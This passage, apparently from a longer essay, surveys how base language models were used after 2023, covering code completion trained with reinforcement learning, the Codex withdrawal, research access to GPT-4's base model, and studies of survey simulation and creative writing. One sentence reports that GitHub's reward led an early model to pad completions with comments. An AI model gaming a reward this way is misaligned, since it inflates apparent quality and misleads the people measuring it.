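0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

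The model therefore does best when it makes only suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of being accepted. Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor could collect reactions to a new version within hours and train on them.

After reinforcement learning, Cursor's Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If the old acceptance rate was 25%, for example, 100 suggestions from the old model would have produced 25 acceptances and 75 rejections. In the same situations, the new model would make 79 suggestions, with about 25 acceptances and 54 rejections. On these figures, reinforcement learning mainly reduced unwanted suggestions. A predictor with a good filter might achieve some of the same effect, but Cursor compared the new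 model only with its predecessor.

GitHub announced a new completion model for Copilot in October 2025. It trained the model on more recent code, fine-tuned it to fill gaps in the middle of files, and then used reinforcement learning to reward suggestions that were correct, relevant and helpful. Programmers accepted suggestions 12% more often and kept 20% more of the suggested text, measured in characters. Suggestions also arrived faster. Because GitHub changed several things at once, its results don't isolate the contribution of reinforcement learning. The reward also led an early version to write longer completions padded with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for them.

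## Who kept using base models after 2023

Code completion kept next-token predictors in wide commercial use for several years. Elsewhere, researchers were the people who most wanted base models. OpenAI's attempt to withdraw code-davinci-002 in March 2023 showed how much they relied on that model.

### The Codex withdrawal

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI emailed customers to say that it would stop supporting four of its Codex programming models, including code-davinci-002, on 23 March. It told them to switch to gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI gave the improved coding ability of its GPT-3.5 models as the reason, and noted that Codex had been a free, limited beta since 2021. A user copied the email into the forum thread *Who is still using Codex?*

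Nobody outside OpenAI had Codex's weights (its trained parameters), so the shutdown would have made published experiments impossible to repeat. The newsletter AI Snake Oil found 96 computer science preprints since August 2021 that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. Its article *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* calls this a likely undercount because the search missed work published elsewhere and papers still in draft. Some of the 96 may have discussed Codex without running it, though.

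OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to keep supporting the model for researchers, writing "We didn't realize how much people liked this model", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023). Researchers had to apply, and AI Snake Oil objected that OpenAI had not explained who would qualify and was offering access only "for a limited period of time". OpenAI did keep the model running, and its *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a 15-minute interruption on 2 June, ten weeks after the announced shutdown. The company shut the model down in January 2024, along with its other old base models.

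A spokesperson, Logan Kilpatrick, defended the short notice on the grounds that the model was a free beta with heavy rate limits, not one of OpenAI's "actual widely available models". OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but warns that previews may get only about two weeks.

The developer Simon Willison thought that ending support for the Codex API damaged OpenAI's reputation as a company to build on. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, also noted that people were using the model for many things besides code, partly because it was free. One forum user who was still building on Codex gave "It's free" as his first reason. The model's popularity is therefore a poor measure of what anyone would have paid for a base model.

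His prompts also did not work on ChatGPT without changes, text-davinci-003 failed at his task, and he found gpt-3.5-turbo too specialised. Other users pointed out that code-davinci-002 accepted about 8,000 tokens, twice as many as gpt-3.5-turbo, and that Codex could fill a gap in the middle of a text, which the chat interface could not. The long context suited research on few-shot prompting because it left room for more worked examples. A researcher posting as jkronand, who had been preparing a tutorial on prompting methods for school mathematics problems, complained that all the recent papers in that field had used code-davinci-002.

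Researchers also had reason to value code-davinci-002 because it was the untuned model behind GPT-3.5, as Ye and colleagues confirm. Once it was gone, outsiders could no longer compare a GPT-3.5 model with its own base model.

### Research access to GPT-4's base model

OpenAI never sold the base version of GPT-4 but gave some researchers access to it. Zhao and colleagues used the model through OpenAI's Researcher Access Program to test the URIAL prompt.

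In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4's base version as a contrast with four tuned commercial models. Each simulation covered 14 days, with one model controlling eight countries and choosing among 27 actions, from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers expected the base model to act with less care for safety and to be unrepresentative of deployed models, so they reported its results separately. They also had to leave the history of past actions out of its prompts, because it could take in less text than the others.

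The forum discussion *Impressions from base GPT-4* gives the fullest account of what the model was like to use. Its opening post described access as very selective. A user called janus, who had worked extensively with earlier base models, had access but was still waiting for OpenAI's permission to share any outputs. Janus usually generated four continuations of 100 tokens and picked one to extend. Janus found that at least one of the four was nearly always worth continuing, and that the model made far more sense on technical subjects than code-davinci-002 did.

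GPT-4's base version was also harder to prompt. According to janus, earlier base models could continue a slightly incoherent text, while this one tended to go wrong or end the document. Gwern Branwen suggested that this was because a better predictor extracts more from every detail of a prompt, including details the writer didn't intend. If so, base models could become less convenient as they become more capable, which would weaken the competitiveness claim. The model's low scores with the URIAL prompt fit this idea, but that prompt was not written for GPT-4, and janus had worked with the model at length only twice.

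Researchers can still apply to OpenAI's Researcher Access Program for up to $1,000 in credits. According to the *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, the credits are for "publicly available models", which would not include GPT-4's base version. In July 2026 OpenAI began offering 100,000 academics free use of ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) pointed out that the offer did not include access to weights and training data, a central request of people who study AI itself. OpenAI and Anthropic say that restricting access to weights helps prevent misuse.

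### Downloadable base models

In February 2023, Meta offered researchers the weights of LLaMA, a family of base models with up to 65 billion parameters, and copies spread online within about a week. In July it released Llama 2 in base and chat versions, under a licence that let most companies use it commercially. Anyone with suitable hardware could now run a base model without relying on a seller to keep it available.

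Several developers have continued to publish base models. In 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI released the base versions of two of their largest models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, so Munjal and colleagues could compare them with the tuned versions. The Allen Institute for AI published base versions of its Olmo 3 models. Alibaba released base versions of Qwen3 models with up to 30 billion parameters, but not of the largest, which has 235 billion. OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, came only in tuned form.

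Many people who download a base model want to train it further. In *RSI-Master* (2026), for example, AI agents had 12 hours to improve a base model (Qwen3-4B-Base or Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base) on their own, with the developer's tuned version as the standard to match. This use shows demand for base models as a starting point for further training, but it is little evidence of demand for them as finished products.

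Published weights do not guarantee easy access either. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, takes up 810 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter, so holding it in memory takes eleven processors with 80 gigabytes each. Training it further takes far more processors, and one participant in the discussion of GPT-4's base version estimated a minimum of about 100. Most researchers therefore rent access from a hosting company, which can stop offering the model.

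In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) used a base model to check whether tuning had caused a bias. They asked models to rate how winning or losing small sums would feel, from −50 to +50. Most of the tuned models rated gains more strongly than equal losses, possibly because tuning had taught them to be agreeable. But the base version of Llama 3.1 405B had the same bias, with an average rating of about +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing it, so tuning was probably not the only cause.

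Marks and Vollberg ran the base model through a hosted service on 3 February 2026. The provider had withdrawn it by June, when they began their main data collection with corrected prompts, so they could not repeat the test and reported the result as preliminary. As with Codex three years earlier, the research depended on a model that a company no longer found worthwhile to offer.

### Instruction data in recent base models

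A recent base model may not show what training on human text alone produces. Its training text may include other models' outputs, as *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* warns, and some developers add instruction data on purpose.

According to its 2024 technical report on Qwen2, Alibaba mixed instruction data into pre-training to improve the model's ability to follow instructions. The Allen Institute included instruction data and written-out reasoning in the last stages of training the Olmo 3 base models. This training is still next-token prediction, so the models are pure predictors in the broad sense, but they are borderline in the strict sense because they were trained on some of the kinds of demonstrations previously used in supervised fine-tuning.

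Newer base models behave in a way that is consistent with this. Zhao and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, given suitable settings but no example answers, scored 6.25 out of 10 on first answers, against 8.27 for the tuned version. GPT-3 often failed to answer plain requests at all. The comparison with GPT-3 is loose, because the newer model also learned from much more text and the web now contains many conversations with chatbots.

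A base model that already answers questions is more convenient and therefore more competitive. But if it has learned to predict what an AI assistant would write, it has lost some of the safety advantage that Hubinger and colleagues saw in predicting what humans would write.

### Simulating survey respondents

Market researchers and social scientists would like to use language models in place of some human respondents. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether base or tuned models are better at this. The study used 59 four-choice questions about economics from a Pew Research Center survey of Americans, and three base models, each paired with its tuned version.

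In the first task, emulation, the model played one respondent at a time and answered in its own words. A second model then sorted the replies into the survey's four categories. In the second task, estimation, the model directly predicted what percentage of people would choose each answer. The team did this for the whole population and for six groups, such as Republicans and people with high incomes.

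One measure of error was the total variation distance:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(i) − Q(i)|

P(i) is the share of people who chose answer i, and Q(i) is the model's share. The distance is the fraction of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. If people split 40, 30, 20 and 10% and a model gives 25% to each answer, the distance is 0.20. The table shows the average distance over the seven populations, and lower is better.

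| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, tuned | Estimation, base | Estimation, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models were clearly better at emulation. Tuned models gave similar replies whoever they were supposed to be, even at a setting that increases variety. By one measure of shared wording, their replies were 8 to 14 times as similar to each other as the base models' were. Tuned models also exaggerated the differences between groups to about twice their real size, which suggests stereotyping, while base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size.

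However, the base models did not do well in absolute terms. Giving every answer an equal share would have produced an error of 0.271, and the base models beat that in only 11 of 21 comparisons. They beat the equal split in 20 of 21 on a measure that penalizes a model less when its answer is next to the right one on the scale.

A customer who only wants to know how a population would answer can also get a better estimate by asking a tuned model for the percentages. With this method, the larger tuned Olmo model had an error of 0.185, and Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial assistant, had 0.142. Base models have the advantage when someone needs individual replies, for instance to try out interview questions or to fill a simulated town with varied people.

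Grief-Albert and colleagues could not test whether the pattern holds for the strongest models, because the developers of those models do not release base versions. The two "base" families they used, Qwen3 and Olmo 3, come from developers that have put instruction data into pre-training. If that data reduces variety, a base model trained without it might do better still.

### Randomness and original writing

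Tuning also makes models more predictable in tasks where predictability is a fault. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions, at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. One tuned version had only supervised fine-tuning, and the other three were also trained on preference data.

They first asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers. By a standard statistical measure, the tuned models' answers were roughly ten times or more further from an even spread than the base models'. Meta's own tuned version answered 7 most of the time. The base models also chose 7 most often, as do people asked for a random number, so tuning seems to have strengthened a preference already present in the training text.

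When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, the tuned models most often produced no repeats, while the base models most often produced three. Ten random draws from eleven numbers contain about three repeats on average, and only about one such sequence in 650 has none.

West and Potts acknowledge that nobody needs a language model to pick random numbers, so they then tested models on games in which a predictable player loses. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent was a program that could see the model's probabilities and always countered its most likely move. In hide-and-seek, the same kind of program searched whichever of several hiding places the model was most likely to choose. The table shows the 70-billion-parameter models' wins minus losses, as a percentage of rounds.

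| Model | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Supervised and preference training (DPO) | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Full Tulu 3 training, including reinforcement learning | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's tuned version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The supervised model, which is still a predictor in the broad sense, kept more of the base model's unpredictability than the others. But the opponent was an extreme case because it could read the player's probabilities, which real opponents can't do. An assistant that can run code could also play perfectly by calling a random number generator, so unpredictability is a commercial advantage of base models that is easy to replace.

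Base models are harder to replace for original writing. West and Potts had the 70-billion-parameter models, one base and two tuned, each write five four-line poems on each of four topics. They paid people to compare the poems in pairs, separately for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. A base-model poem won for originality on all four topics, but none won for pleasantness and one won for overall preference. Judges' overall preferences correlated somewhat with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08).

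This contest was small, and the models got only a plain request, so a better prompt might have drawn more original work from the tuned models. Still, the result agrees with the experience behind *I Am Code*, a 2023 book of poems generated by code-davinci-002. Its editors thought poems got worse as newer models received more tuning. The result also suggests why the market did not reward originality. The typical judge preferred pleasant poems, and the base model's poems had a median preference rank of 10.5 in sets of 15, so a company that chose its model by average ratings would have dropped the one that wrote the most original poems.

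### Whether these uses could pay for a frontier model

Base models remained useful to people who wanted a varied sample of what humans might write, needed an untuned model for comparison, or wanted to do their own tuning. No figures have been published for the revenue from these uses, but most signs suggest it is small. Codex was free. OpenAI supports academic research with credits and a commitment of more than $250 million through 2027, rather than treating it as a major source of income. People who want to train a base model can download one without paying its developer.

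Suppose a developer spent $100 million on pre-training and had to recover it in one year from base-model sales alone. At $2 per million tokens, the price of davinci-002, it would have to sell 50 trillion tokens, or about 137 billion a day. In March 2021, all of OpenAI's API models together generated 4.5 billion words a day, or roughly 6 billion tokens. The developer would need about 23 times that volume, not counting the cost of running the model. At $20 per million tokens, davinci's old price, it would need more than twice the 2021 volume. Uses such as simulated respondents and experimental poetry are unlikely to create demand close to either level.

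A company that sells an assistant has already paid to train the base model underneath it, so sales of the base model only need to cover the extra cost of offering it, mainly for hardware to serve it and work to prevent misuse. Small uses could cover that, and OpenAI kept davinci-002 available on roughly those terms for nearly three years after January 2024. Without an assistant's revenue, a developer that sold only a strict predictor would have to pay for pre-training from the predictor's sales, and code completion is the only use so far that has attracted millions of paying customers.
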